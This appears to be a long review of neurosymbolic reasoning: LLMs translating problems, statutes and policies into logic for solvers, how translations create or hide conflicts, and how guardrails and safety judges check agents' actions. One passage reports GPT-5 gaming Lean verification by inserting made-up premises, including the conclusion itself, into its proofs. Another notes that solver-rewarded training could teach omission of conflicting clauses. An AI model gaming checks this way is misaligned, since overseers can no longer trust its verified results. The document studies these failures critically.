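Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, have an LLM translate a whole problem into logic, then use a solver or theorem prover to find the answer. One bad formula can make the whole translation unusable. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) reduces this risk by having the LLM attempt the proof first and using a theorem prover, Prover9, to check individual steps.

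In the earlier clinic example, the premises are that every clinic in the county is closed on Sundays and that the Elm Street practice is a clinic in the county. The statement to judge is that the practice is open on Sundays.

1. The LLM writes a list of inferences and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain. One inference might be "The Elm Street practice is closed on Sundays", which cites both premises.
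2. The system translates each inference separately, and Prover9 checks whether it follows from the statements it cites. The system discards any that fail.
3. If the LLM's verdict was true or false, it stands. If it was "uncertain", Prover9 tries to prove the statement, and then its opposite, from the premises and the inferences that passed.

If the translation treats "closed" as "not open", Prover9 can prove the opposite here, and the verdict changes from "uncertain" to "false". A "false" verdict means that the statement conflicts with the premises, so this tests conflict detection as well as entailment.

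Canoğlu and Qara tested five LLMs on four sets of logic problems. The table gives accuracy on the two hardest: FOLIO, which experts wrote, and ProverQA, whose problems need six to nine steps. For the LLM alone, it shows the better result from two prompts, one for an immediate label and one for written reasoning before the label.

| Model | FOLIO, LLM alone | FOLIO, with prover | ProverQA, LLM alone | ProverQA, with prover |
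|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.9% | 89.0% | 59.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 79.1% | 87.4% | 59.0% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 88.5% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85.2% | 88.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 85.2% | 88.5% | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The prover improved every model's score, but the models that scored highest without it gained only a few points. On ProverQA, Gemini gained 19.1 points and Qwen gained 2.4. With the prover, all five models scored within a few points of one another.

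Handing the whole translated problem to Prover9 was less successful. On FOLIO, it did worse than the LLM alone for four of the five models, but it beat the LLM alone for four of the five on ProverQA.

The LLMs' mistakes mostly came from ending their proofs too soon. Across the three datasets that allow "uncertain" as an answer, they labelled 30.8% of the false statements uncertain and only 2.7% true, so they rarely mistook conflict for agreement. About 93% of the inferences they wrote passed Prover9's check. On ProverQA, the proofs that ended in a mistaken "uncertain" were mostly valid but only about half as long as the successful ones.

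Prover9's second attempt raised the share of false statements the system recognised from 66.5% to 82.3%. But Canoğlu and Qara didn't give the LLMs a second attempt, such as a prompt to continue the proof. Repairs that used only the premises, without the checked inferences, achieved most of the gain. Some of the gain may therefore come from trying again, which a purely neural system could also do.

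The prover changed 378 verdicts, and 326 of the new verdicts were right. Of the 52 wrong ones, 41 came from translations whose premises contradicted one another, which allowed Prover9 to prove any conclusion it tried. A system built to detect conflicts would be especially vulnerable to this error because it would report contradictions that the translation had introduced.

### A known conflict in the tax code

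The strongest-looking margin in legal work comes from a single case. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) examines section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people exclude some of the profit from selling their home from taxable income. The limit is $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a couple filing jointly. People who have to move before meeting a two-year requirement, for instance because of a new job, get a reduced limit. The law reduces the individual or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't specify which applies when only one spouse fails to meet the requirement.

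Suppose the husband qualifies fully and the wife has completed *m* of the 24 months. The two readings give these limits:

- Reducing only the wife's limit gives 250,000 + 250,000 × *m*/24.
- Reducing the joint limit gives 500,000 × *m*/24.

At 12 months, the couple can exclude $375,000 on the first reading and $250,000 on the second. The difference is $250,000 × (1 − *m*/24), so it disappears only at 24 months. Treasury regulations have since adopted the first reading.

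Yadamsuren and colleagues tried three prompts on GPT-4o, running each once. The first asked for any inconsistencies in the section, the second hinted that two of its rules sometimes give different outcomes, and the third quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable". GPT-4o found the problem only with the third prompt. Attaching a version of the rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, did not change this result.

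GPT-4o's success rate of 33% and the finished Prolog program's 100% measure different things, because GPT-4o had to find the conflict in the text of the law, whereas the program reproduced a conflict that people had already found and encoded. GPT-4o's first version of the program contained only one reading of the law, so it couldn't detect any inconsistency. GPT-5 then compared that version with a model of the same section that Lawsky, a legal scholar, had already built with Z3, which exposed four errors, including the missing second reading. After the corrections, the program correctly reported that the two readings give different amounts.

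This study can't show whether the margin shrinks with stronger models, because Yadamsuren and colleagues didn't ask GPT-5 to find the inconsistency without Prolog. The program was useful instead for searching for new cases where the readings diverge. It confirmed that they diverge at every value from 1 to 23 months and agree from 24 months on.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates a system's requirements into formulas and uses a solver to check an LLM's answers to questions about them. Without feedback, 55.4% of the answers passed as correct. This rose to 80.0% when the LLM was told which requirements its answer violated, and to 98.5% when it also received a counterexample from the solver, a specific situation where the answer fails. If the same formulas are used for both feedback and grading, part of the improvement may only show that the LLM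 learned to satisfy them. But the further gain from counterexamples suggests that a solver can help an LLM improve its answers as well as give verdicts in its place.

### Puzzles that need a lot of searching

*Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (Ramírez and Alvarez, 2026) reports even larger gains for small models run on a laptop to solve ordering puzzles. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, translated statements such as "A is to the left of B" into constraints, and a program tried every possible order. This method solved 98.3% of 120 generated puzzles, compared with 70.0% for a majority vote over five of the model's own answers. On 120 puzzles from a public benchmark, the figures were 93.3% and 28.3%.

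Most of the second gain came from hand-written repairs to the translation, not from the solver. The repair code used the original sentence to fix errors such as reversed relations, which raised the share of necessary constraints in Qwen's translations from 47.5% to 98.2%. Without the repairs, the solver got 27.5% of the puzzles right, fewer than the 31.7% Qwen got by answering directly.

The baseline was also weak. Ramírez and Alvarez limited each direct answer to 128 tokens, including any reasoning, while a translation could use up to 1,280. Qwen's direct answers were right for 65% of the puzzles with three objects and only 2.5% of those with seven. A model can't work through a seven-object puzzle in 128 tokens, so the comparison is little evidence of how accurate longer answers would be.

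The solver didn't help consistently. On puzzles with rules about whole groups of tasks, Qwen scored 85.0% by answering directly and 81.7% with the solver. Gemma-3n-E4B gained only 2.5 points with the solver on the public puzzles, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning fell from 18.3% to 4.2% on the group puzzles because it couldn't reliably translate them for the solver.

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares GPT-4o's written reasoning with programs that GPT-4o wrote for a solver. On Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, the solver raised average accuracy from 28.2% to 71.7%. The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with puzzle size. A solver can try an arrangement and backtrack when it reaches a contradiction, while an LLM tends to lose track.

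On EntailmentBank, where the task is to derive a conclusion from everyday scientific facts, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 27.4% when GPT-4o translated the facts into Prolog. The programs often left out unstated knowledge that people use to understand such facts.

Deciding whether two policy clauses conflict is closer to the second task. A pair of clauses has few conditions and needs almost no search, but a reader often has to work out from context whom each clause covers. A solver should help more when many rules interact, as in a staff rota where any two requirements are compatible but no schedule satisfies them all. Most of the comparisons of conflict detectors use pairs.

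### How the gains change with stronger models

Stronger models make fewer mistakes that a solver could correct, which reduces the benefit of adding one, but they also write better formulas for the solver to work on, which increases it.

Canoğlu and Qara's results mainly show the first effect. The three models that did best alone gained 2 to 9 points, and the other two gained 8 to 19. A study by He and Wang found the same in arithmetic. CodeLlama-13B, an old and small model, rose from 22.1% to 38.9% on school maths problems when it wrote programs, while GPT-4o did better without writing programs.

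In the contract study, the second effect was stronger. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote formulas good enough for Z3 to beat the plain LLM. Using Z3 raised Claude's score by 11.4 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 13.8. But Claude gained 19.9 points when it judged its formulas itself, so better translation didn't make the solver necessary.

The clinical study can't separate the effect of better formulas from the effect of the solver, Z3. The pipeline's F1 was 0.713 higher than DeepSeek-V3.1's and 0.563 higher than GPT-5's, but Xie and Du used only DeepSeek to write the formulas. Running the pipeline with GPT-5 as the translator would show how much it gains from better formulas. Giving GPT-5 the solver's definitions and DeepSeek's formulas would show how much of the remaining lead comes from Z3.

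## What is lost when ordinary language is translated into logic

If Z3 determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, its answer is guaranteed to be correct, though for some difficult inputs it returns "unknown". The guarantee doesn't cover whether the formulas match the text that a person or an LLM translated into them. In Xie and Du's study, only 80.1% of the translated rules matched the guideline exactly.

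### How a translation creates or hides a conflict

Suppose a hospital has two parking rules, "Night staff must park in the north lot" and "Day staff must not park in the north lot". With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the formulas for an employee *x* are

Night(x) → North(x)

Day(x) → ¬North(x)

Suppose a hospital requires night staff to park in the north lot and forbids day staff to park there. To find a conflict, the solver Z3 looks for an employee who works both shifts. If its input also includes the fact that nobody does, it finds none, so the rules are compatible. But if the translator drops the condition "day" from the second rule, the formula becomes ¬North(x), which bans all staff from the north lot. Night workers are then both required and forbidden to park there, so Z3 reports a conflict that isn't in the hospital's rules.

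A translation can also hide a conflict. Suppose another rule is "Night staff must not park behind the depot", and the north lot is behind the depot. This rule conflicts with the first one. But if the translator writes it as Night(x) → ¬Depot(x), no formula connects "Depot" with "North". Z3 then finds a solution in which a night worker parks in the north lot but not behind the depot, and it reports no conflict. Z3 needs the formula North(x) → Depot(x) to detect the conflict.

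When LLMs translate ordinary language into logic, they sometimes give one concept several symbols. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call this "symbol drift" in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*. They reworded logic problems so that a repeated concept appeared under different names, such as "student" and "the pupil", without changing the logic. LLMs then translated the problems into formulas, and solvers used these to find the answers. Averaged over six tasks, the rewording lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 88% to 57% and DeepSeek-V3's from 86% to 49%. Most of GPT-4's additional errors came from formulas that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, so a user would have had no warning.

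Telling the models to use one symbol per concept made no significant difference, but having them keep a table of equivalent expressions as they translated raised the averages on the reworded problems to 81% for GPT-4 and 80% for DeepSeek-V3. These are old models, and the rewording avoided repeating a term wherever possible, so the problems varied their terms more than most real documents do. But departments that write their policies separately often use different terms for the same thing. Xie and Du's pipeline reduces the problem by mapping drugs and diseases to standard medical codes, which don't exist for the terms in a staff handbook.

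### Assumptions that the text leaves out

Neither parking rule includes the fact that nobody works both shifts, but the correct verdict depends on it. A translator must therefore decide which unstated facts to add. If it adds too few, the solver misses real conflicts. When Wang and colleagues relabelled their contract clauses by strict logic, 18 pairs changed from contradiction to neutral because the contradiction relied on an unstated assumption, and the relabelled set had only 52 contradictions. Lawyers might reasonably treat those 18 pairs as conflicts, but a solver given only the wording would not report them.

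A translator can create conflicts by adding facts that the text doesn't state. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a clause requires each party to return all materials on request, but the LLM's formulas included permissions and continuing obligations that the clause doesn't mention. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a model that, when translating a puzzle, added the assumption that rabbits, squirrels and turtles are separate groups. This is true of real animals, but the puzzle didn't state it, and adding it led to an unsound verdict of "False".

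A version of that model trained to use Z3 detected such an error by testing a statement and then its negation. Both conflicted with the premises, which can happen only if the premises already conflict with one another, and a check of the premises alone confirmed that they did. The test is less useful for detecting conflicts between documents, because a genuine conflict gives the same result. Someone still has to compare the formulas with the text to tell whether the contradiction came from the documents or from the translator.

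Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict, and that a lawyer could then accept or reject them. They haven't tested this, but it would give the lawyer a few specific questions instead of a whole contract to check. Some questions will have no single right answer. For example, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that people use "positive" to mean either "above zero" or "zero or more".

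### Mistranslations that pass verification

A translation can fail by producing a program that doesn't run, or one that runs but has the wrong meaning. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) uses this distinction to score translators. The first kind of failure is visible, so a user could send those cases to a person. For example, 23.6% of the Z3 programs that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for Wang and colleagues' contracts were still unusable after three attempts at repair. When a program runs but has the wrong meaning, the translation appears to have succeeded, so the user may not know that it needs checking.

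In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this second kind in proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, they usually reported failure if they couldn't find a proof, and their "true" and "false" verdicts were right 94–98% of the time.

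The results were worse when the models had to translate first and then write a proof without changing the translation. Over three runs of all the problems, GPT-5 broke this rule by adding made-up premises to 107 of its proofs. In 59 of them, it added the conclusion as a premise, which Lean accepts because the conclusion follows from itself. A program can detect these additions by comparing the two stages, but it can't detect a mistake in the original translation. DeepSeek-R1 mostly made translation mistakes. In a problem from the earlier set-up, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and another LLM checking the translation missed the error.

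*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) prevents the LLM from inserting the answer as a premise. The LLM may propose only basic facts from the document, and only the solver may derive conclusions from them. However, the LLM can still misread a basic fact. In medical calculations, for instance, the system checks that each number has the right type and unit, but the wrong one of two blood-pressure readings would pass that check.

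CPUNeSy has an LLM extract the facts from a contract clause twice and gives an answer only if both sets of facts lead to the same one. With DeepSeek as the LLM, both sets led to the same wrong answer 252 times. Asking an LLM to recheck the facts against the contract stopped 63 of these wrong answers, along with 51 correct ones. The other 189 passed every check. With another model, Seed, the recheck stopped only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 correct ones. An LLM that misreads a clause once is likely to misread it again, so agreement between two readings is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

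The solver still helped when the facts were right. On legal questions that take two to four steps, the LLM K3 scored 98.8% with a solver and 87.9% with the best method without one. But DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, which tended to repeat their misreadings, scored 7.9 points lower with CPUNeSy than without it.

Another remedy is to translate the formulas back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate Texas statutes into formulas, the formulas back into English, and that English into formulas again. A formal tool checked whether the two sets of formulas were equivalent. After repairs, the rules that still failed this check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as those that passed, as measured by an NLI model.

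The check is therefore informative, but it compares the formulas with each other, not directly with the statute. If the first translation of the parking rule drops "day", translating the formula back into English gives "Staff must not park in the north lot". Translating that sentence correctly produces the same wrong formula, so the rule passes the check even though a condition is missing.

### Deciding which statements to compare

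A translator can write down a conflict only if it recognises that two statements concern the same thing. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tests how well LLMs do this when the conflicting evidence is spread over many laboratory reports. It scores only the final answers and uses no solver, so it doesn't directly show whether contradictions are preserved when statements are written in logic.

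In the puzzles, laboratories have repeated one another's experiments, but a copying accident may have flipped all the results in a laboratory's records, turning increases into decreases. If laboratories A and B report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both records were flipped or neither was. If they report opposite directions, exactly one was flipped. If A agrees with B and B agrees with C, but A disagrees with C on another experiment, no combination of flipped and unflipped records can explain all three comparisons.

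The full puzzles have 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. One combination satisfies 23 constraints, another satisfies 22, and no other satisfies more than 21. The models had to find the best combination, either from the constraints or from 44 short reports that didn't identify which experiments were shared.

In one version of the reports, the second-best combination fitted expected biology better than the best one. For example, the best combination might imply that a treatment lowers a protein it normally raises. Zeevi and colleagues removed this advantage in another version by reversing both reports of selected experiments. Two laboratories that disagreed before the reversal still disagree after it, so the constraints stay the same. The table shows how often each model found the best combination in 48 puzzles.

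| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints themselves | 90% | 96% |
| Reports, with biology favouring the runner-up | 65% | 27% |
| Reports, with biology favouring neither | 77% | 79% |
| Biology favouring the runner-up, plus a request to formalise | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus a sentence explaining that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

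Claude chose the runner-up in 71% of the puzzles where biology favoured it, and in 2% of those where it didn't. This resembles the bias toward plausible conclusions that Bertolazzi and colleagues found with syllogisms. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected, and the difference between its scores on the two versions of the reports wasn't statistically significant.

Both models could solve nearly all the puzzles when given the constraints directly, so a solver could have added little at that stage. Claude's difficulty seems to have come earlier, in working out which reports belonged together or how much weight to give them. One sentence about the design of the experiments more than doubled its score, even though the sentence didn't identify any of the pairs.

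The records were artificial, and an LLM supplied the biological expectations. A scientist might also have good reason to distrust a record that contradicts well-established biology. Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints is always better science.

### Symbols with unintended meanings

Some neurosymbolic systems start from images or other data rather than text. A network learns to assign symbols to the data, and its training rewards it when those symbols satisfy a set of rules. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a network that receives three images of handwritten digits and is required only to make its readings of the first two add up to its reading of the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

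A driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, since the car has to stop either way. Its decisions are still correct and satisfy every rule, but the mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

An LLM that translates policies is less likely to make such extreme errors, because it has already learned how people use words like "pedestrian". But training it with feedback from a solver, as Wang and colleagues propose, could reintroduce them. If the LLM were rewarded only for producing formulas that don't contradict one another, it could learn to leave out the clauses that conflict. Such training would need a separate check that the formulas match the text.

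### Sound conclusions that mislead

Even a perfect translation may not capture what readers take a sentence to mean. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) make this argument in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* about systems that accept a claim if it follows logically from verified facts. Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%, and a system has to check the claim "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%."

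The claim passes, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. But people who hear "A or B" normally infer that B is a real possibility. They will conclude that tariffs for other countries might rise too, and nothing in the verified fact supports this.

Another example relies on conditional perfection, the habit of reading "if" as "if and only if". The verified fact also implies "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%", since the tariffs will rise whatever happens to interest rates. A reader will probably infer, wrongly, that a cut in interest rates would prevent the rise.

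Chan and colleagues propose having an LLM list the inferences that people would draw from a claim, then checking those inferences with logic as well. The claim's score would fall with each inference that the facts don't support. They also consider three objections to their argument:

- **Designers could add a second test alongside logical soundness.** Chan and colleagues reply that requiring claims to pass both would reject acceptable statements. If the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates by 0.5%, people reasonably infer that it may not, although this doesn't follow in formal logic. Rejecting only claims that fail both tests would still let the misleading tariff claims through.
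- **People who spread misinformation prefer simple assertions.** They reply that someone could optimise an LLM to produce claims that pass a logical filter and still mislead.
- **Users could read the derivation and judge for themselves.** They reply that many users won't do this, or won't notice the problem if they do. If users ask an LLM to read the derivation for them, the system again depends on the LLM's judgement.

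The tariff examples do show that reasoning can be sound without being honest. But the paper is a position paper without experiments, so it's unclear how often real claims mislead in these ways or whether the proposed remedy works. The second reply is also speculative. The first reply is the strongest, though it doesn't rule out an additional test specifically for misleading implications, which is close to what Chan and colleagues recommend.

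Their argument is about misleading claims more than contradictions, but conditional perfection can affect rule conflicts too. Suppose one policy lets employees work from home if their manager approves, and another lets them do so if the office is closed. Taken literally, the policies are compatible. Someone who reads the first as "only if their manager approves" will see a conflict whenever the office is closed and the manager hasn't approved. A solver can show that the two readings give different results, but not which one the employer intended.

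### Why formal mathematics depends less on translation

AI systems that write mathematical proofs also rely on a program to check their logic, with much better results than in law or medicine. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

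A person can check that this code proves the right theorem without reading all 13 million lines. Anthropic's technical account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that humans wrote the one-line statement of the goal, and a separate program confirmed that it matches the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The agents wrote tens of thousands of intermediate statements, and some early ones were false. A false intermediate statement can waste effort, but it can't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean checks every step from the axioms to the goal.

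Translation still matters when the goal has no agreed formal version. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a maximum. The right translation is that there is some point *x* whose value is at least as high as that of every point *y*. If the translator swaps the order of "some *x*" and "every *y*", the statement becomes that for every *y* there is some *x* with a value at least as high. This is trivially true, since *x* can equal *y*, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

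The guarantee also assumes that the checker works. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a since-fixed bug in Lean that made a false proof appear correct, though it required an extra axiom that Anthropic's proof doesn't use.

A handbook is much harder to check, because each clause is a separate premise that someone has to translate. A mistake in translating any of the local government's 1,755 HR clauses can create or hide a conflict. There is also no equivalent of Mathlib that provides an agreed formal version of "The supervisor shall approve all requests".

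### The cost of solving

Solvers have a reputation for being slow because satisfiability, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, is NP-complete. It's easy to check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve every other problem whose answers are easy to check. Whether one exists is an open question, known as P versus NP.

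Computer scientists had long assumed the stronger exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Such a proof means that the worst-case time grows more slowly than the hypothesis required, but it could still grow too fast for large problems.

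This makes little difference to checking policies. Two rules with 20 yes-or-no conditions between them allow about a million combinations, which a computer can try one by one in seconds, and a solver needs to try far fewer. According to lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), solvers are often very efficient in practice, although some real problems do take exponential time. Large staff rotas could be among them. The amount of computation also rises sharply when a system attaches a probability to every fact, because it may have to add up the probabilities of a huge number of combinations, as Marra and colleagues explain.

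For a handbook, checking the translation takes the most work. An expert who spent two minutes comparing each of the 1,755 clauses with its formula would need more than 58 hours.

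## Evidence from safety checkers built on similarity, language models and rules

A safety checker checks whether an AI system's output or planned action contradicts a source or breaks a rule or policy. It might compare a chatbot's summary with the original document, or a booking agent's next step with the airline's refund rules. Developers also call these components guardrails. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses that term for any algorithm that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and decides whether to intervene. Safety checking is a form of conflict detection that treats the source, rule or policy as correct, so only the output or action can be at fault.

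Some guardrails rely on similarity. Nvidia's NeMo toolkit, which Dong and colleagues reviewed, embeds each user message and looks up the most similar stored examples. This is a good way to recognise a topic, but permitted and forbidden actions often share a topic. For example, an airline may let customers cancel next week's flight but not yesterday's, and the two requests differ only in the date. Rules can also be very similar to each other. *AdaGuard* (2026) points out that a failed attempt at an operation violates a ban on attempting it but not a ban on completing it. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for checkers, therefore includes rules that match a conversation's topic but that the conversation doesn't violate.

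### A similarity threshold that flags everything

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tests whether similarity can detect hallucinations, which are answers that the source documents don't support. The main detector averages three scores, which measure how far the answer's embedding is from that of the nearest document, how weakly the documents entail the answer according to an NLI classifier, and how many of the answer's words have no close match in the documents. A higher average marks the answer as more suspicious.

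Sinha set the threshold by conformal calibration, which fixes the share of hallucinations that the detector must catch. The method scores a set of known hallucinations and places the threshold so that about 95% of the scores lie at or above it. With 629 hallucinations, the threshold is the 32nd lowest score. If new hallucinations resemble the known ones, the detector will catch at least 95% of them on average. But the calibration uses no faithful answers, so it doesn't limit false alarms.

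| Test set | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval (ChatGPT) | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth (several LLMs) | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio (GPT-3) | 96.5% | 50% |

For the first set, Sinha made hallucinations by pairing documents with answers to other questions. These scored 0.49 on average and faithful answers scored 0.11, so they were easy to separate. On HaluEval, hallucinations averaged 0.33 and faithful answers 0.30. Catching 95% of the HaluEval hallucinations required lowering the threshold to 0.06, which also flagged every faithful answer in the test. In a sample of 30 HaluEval errors, 87% were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences from the source.

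These figures look bad largely because the required detection rate is so high. A detector that flagged answers at random would have to flag 95% of the faithful ones to catch 95% of the hallucinations. RAGTruth's 87.7% is slightly better than guessing, and HaluEval's 100% is slightly worse. On HaluEval, the detector was still worse than random at lower targets. It flagged 90% of the faithful answers with a target of 80%, and an estimated 78% with a target of 67%. The 50% on WikiBio is much better than guessing, but it is based on only about 19 faithful texts, because 92% of the set's 238 texts contain hallucinations.

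On HaluEval, the LLM GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers (an appendix gives 11%). Sinha concludes that reasoning solves a task that similarity can't. However, the prompt allowed only a one-word verdict, so the result can't show the benefit of written reasoning. Reading both texts together isn't enough either, since a cross-encoder built to rank search results did this and flagged 99% of the faithful answers. A pair of NLI classifiers caught 93% of the hallucinations and flagged 57% of the faithful answers, which is poor but far better than guessing. A likely reason for the difference is that the classifiers were trained to distinguish entailment from contradiction, while the cross-encoder was trained to score relevance.

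### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

A checker can also reach the right verdict without using the rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that kept personal data for 400 days when a rule required it to delete the data within 90. A guard model, a classifier trained to spot violations, correctly flagged the case. It still flagged the case after the researchers deleted the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one.

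When Sadhu and colleagues changed or removed the rule, none of the fast detectors they tested became less accurate. Some detectors, such as Llama Guard 3, never receive the rule, so this was inevitable for them. But one guard received the rule and correctly identified the governing clause 91–95% of the time, and its verdict still barely changed when they replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour. They call this "rule blindness" and found that step-by-step reasoning avoided it.

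*LPG* (2026) found a similar pattern when it removed only the rules that each unsafe sample violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose LLM, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a larger model specialised for checking policies, did so in only 36%. Specialised training may teach a model what violations usually look like and make it less sensitive to the policy it is given.

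General LLMs do respond to what a policy means, but they also respond to how it is worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested four small LLMs as judges of records of agents' actions. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32–71% of the verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts, beyond those that changed when the same prompt was repeated.

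Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength", but their figures for the two differ by a factor of at least three. Sensitivity to wording is still a problem. Of the verdicts that changed after rewrites that kept the meaning, between 18% and 43% were reversals on clear-cut cases. For three of the four models, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions into their own section at the front. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, showed no extra changes after such rewrites.

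### Safety requirements that code can enforce

Ordinary code has neither problem if the facts it needs are in a database. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies symbolic guardrails for AI agents (LLMs that act through software tools). For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, a few lines of code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer and that no part of the journey has taken place. The two cancellation requests that are almost identical by similarity score differ in a field that the code reads directly.

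Of the 126 requirements examined for three kinds of agent, code could enforce 93, or 74%. It could enforce 42 of 51 for customer service, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks.

The other 33 requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. One was that the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". That makes the rule enforceable but also changes it, because the code would block compensation for a customer who asks for "something for my trouble".

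The 74% also applies only to precisely stated requirements. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, and 68 had no written policy or only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven had requirements precise enough to check. The study used two of those seven, and an LLM wrote the medical policy when asked for verifiable rules.

In this study, agents completed at least as many tasks with guardrails as without them, despite the common worry that guardrails make agents less useful by blocking too much. The table compares agents that had the policy only in their prompt with agents that also had guardrails.

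| Agent and task | Runs with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5, airline | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5, in-car assistant | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-5, medical records | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guardrails were certain to cut the violation count to zero, because the same code blocks violations and counts them. Only the last two gains in completed tasks are statistically significant, and the medical gain shrinks from 8 points to 3 when compared with a version of the agent that has more general tools. Hong and colleagues suggest that guardrails help because a blocked action returns an error message identifying the rule it would break, so the agent can try something else.

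### Rules applied to unfamiliar tools

One of the researchers wrote those guardrails by hand for each agent's own tools. Zhang and Jiang (2026) show in *Owner-Harm* what can happen when rules written for one set of tools are applied to another. Their checker combines 46 logic rules with other layers, including an LLM. It caught all 176 harmful scenarios in one benchmark and raised no false alarms. On a second benchmark of 27 tasks, the rules alone caught one (3.7%) and the whole system caught four (14.8%).

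Zhang and Jiang had derived the rules from patterns in the first benchmark, where agents run scripts and read files. Agents in the second benchmark send payments and emails, and a rule that names one tool has no effect on another. This resembles the translation error in which no formula connects "Depot" with "North". A designer could block every tool that the rules don't mention, but the agent then couldn't do much of its legitimate work.

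For comparison, a general-purpose LLM with no special training caught 62.7% of the harmful cases in the first benchmark and 59.3% in the second. It also flagged 15.9% of the harmless cases in the first. The stability of the LLM's detection rate is less certain than the collapse in the rules' rate, because the second benchmark had only 27 tasks, which gives the 59.3% figure a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 75%. The LLM's input also changed from the agent's planned tool call in the first benchmark to a description of the harmful goal in the second, which probably made the harm easier to recognise.

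### A neural checker that learns from a formal one

Developers can combine the two kinds of checker by using one to train the other. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots' plans, which are short programs such as "turn left, but stop if you see a pedestrian". A model checker can prove whether a plan obeys a rule by examining every sequence of states the plan could lead to. But somebody first has to write the rule in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "next". RepV is meant to check new rules in plain English, without anyone having to translate them into temporal logic.

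1. An LLM reads a plan and a rule, decides whether the plan complies, and explains why.
2. During training, the model checker judges the same plan against a handwritten formula for the rule. This shows whether the LLM was right.
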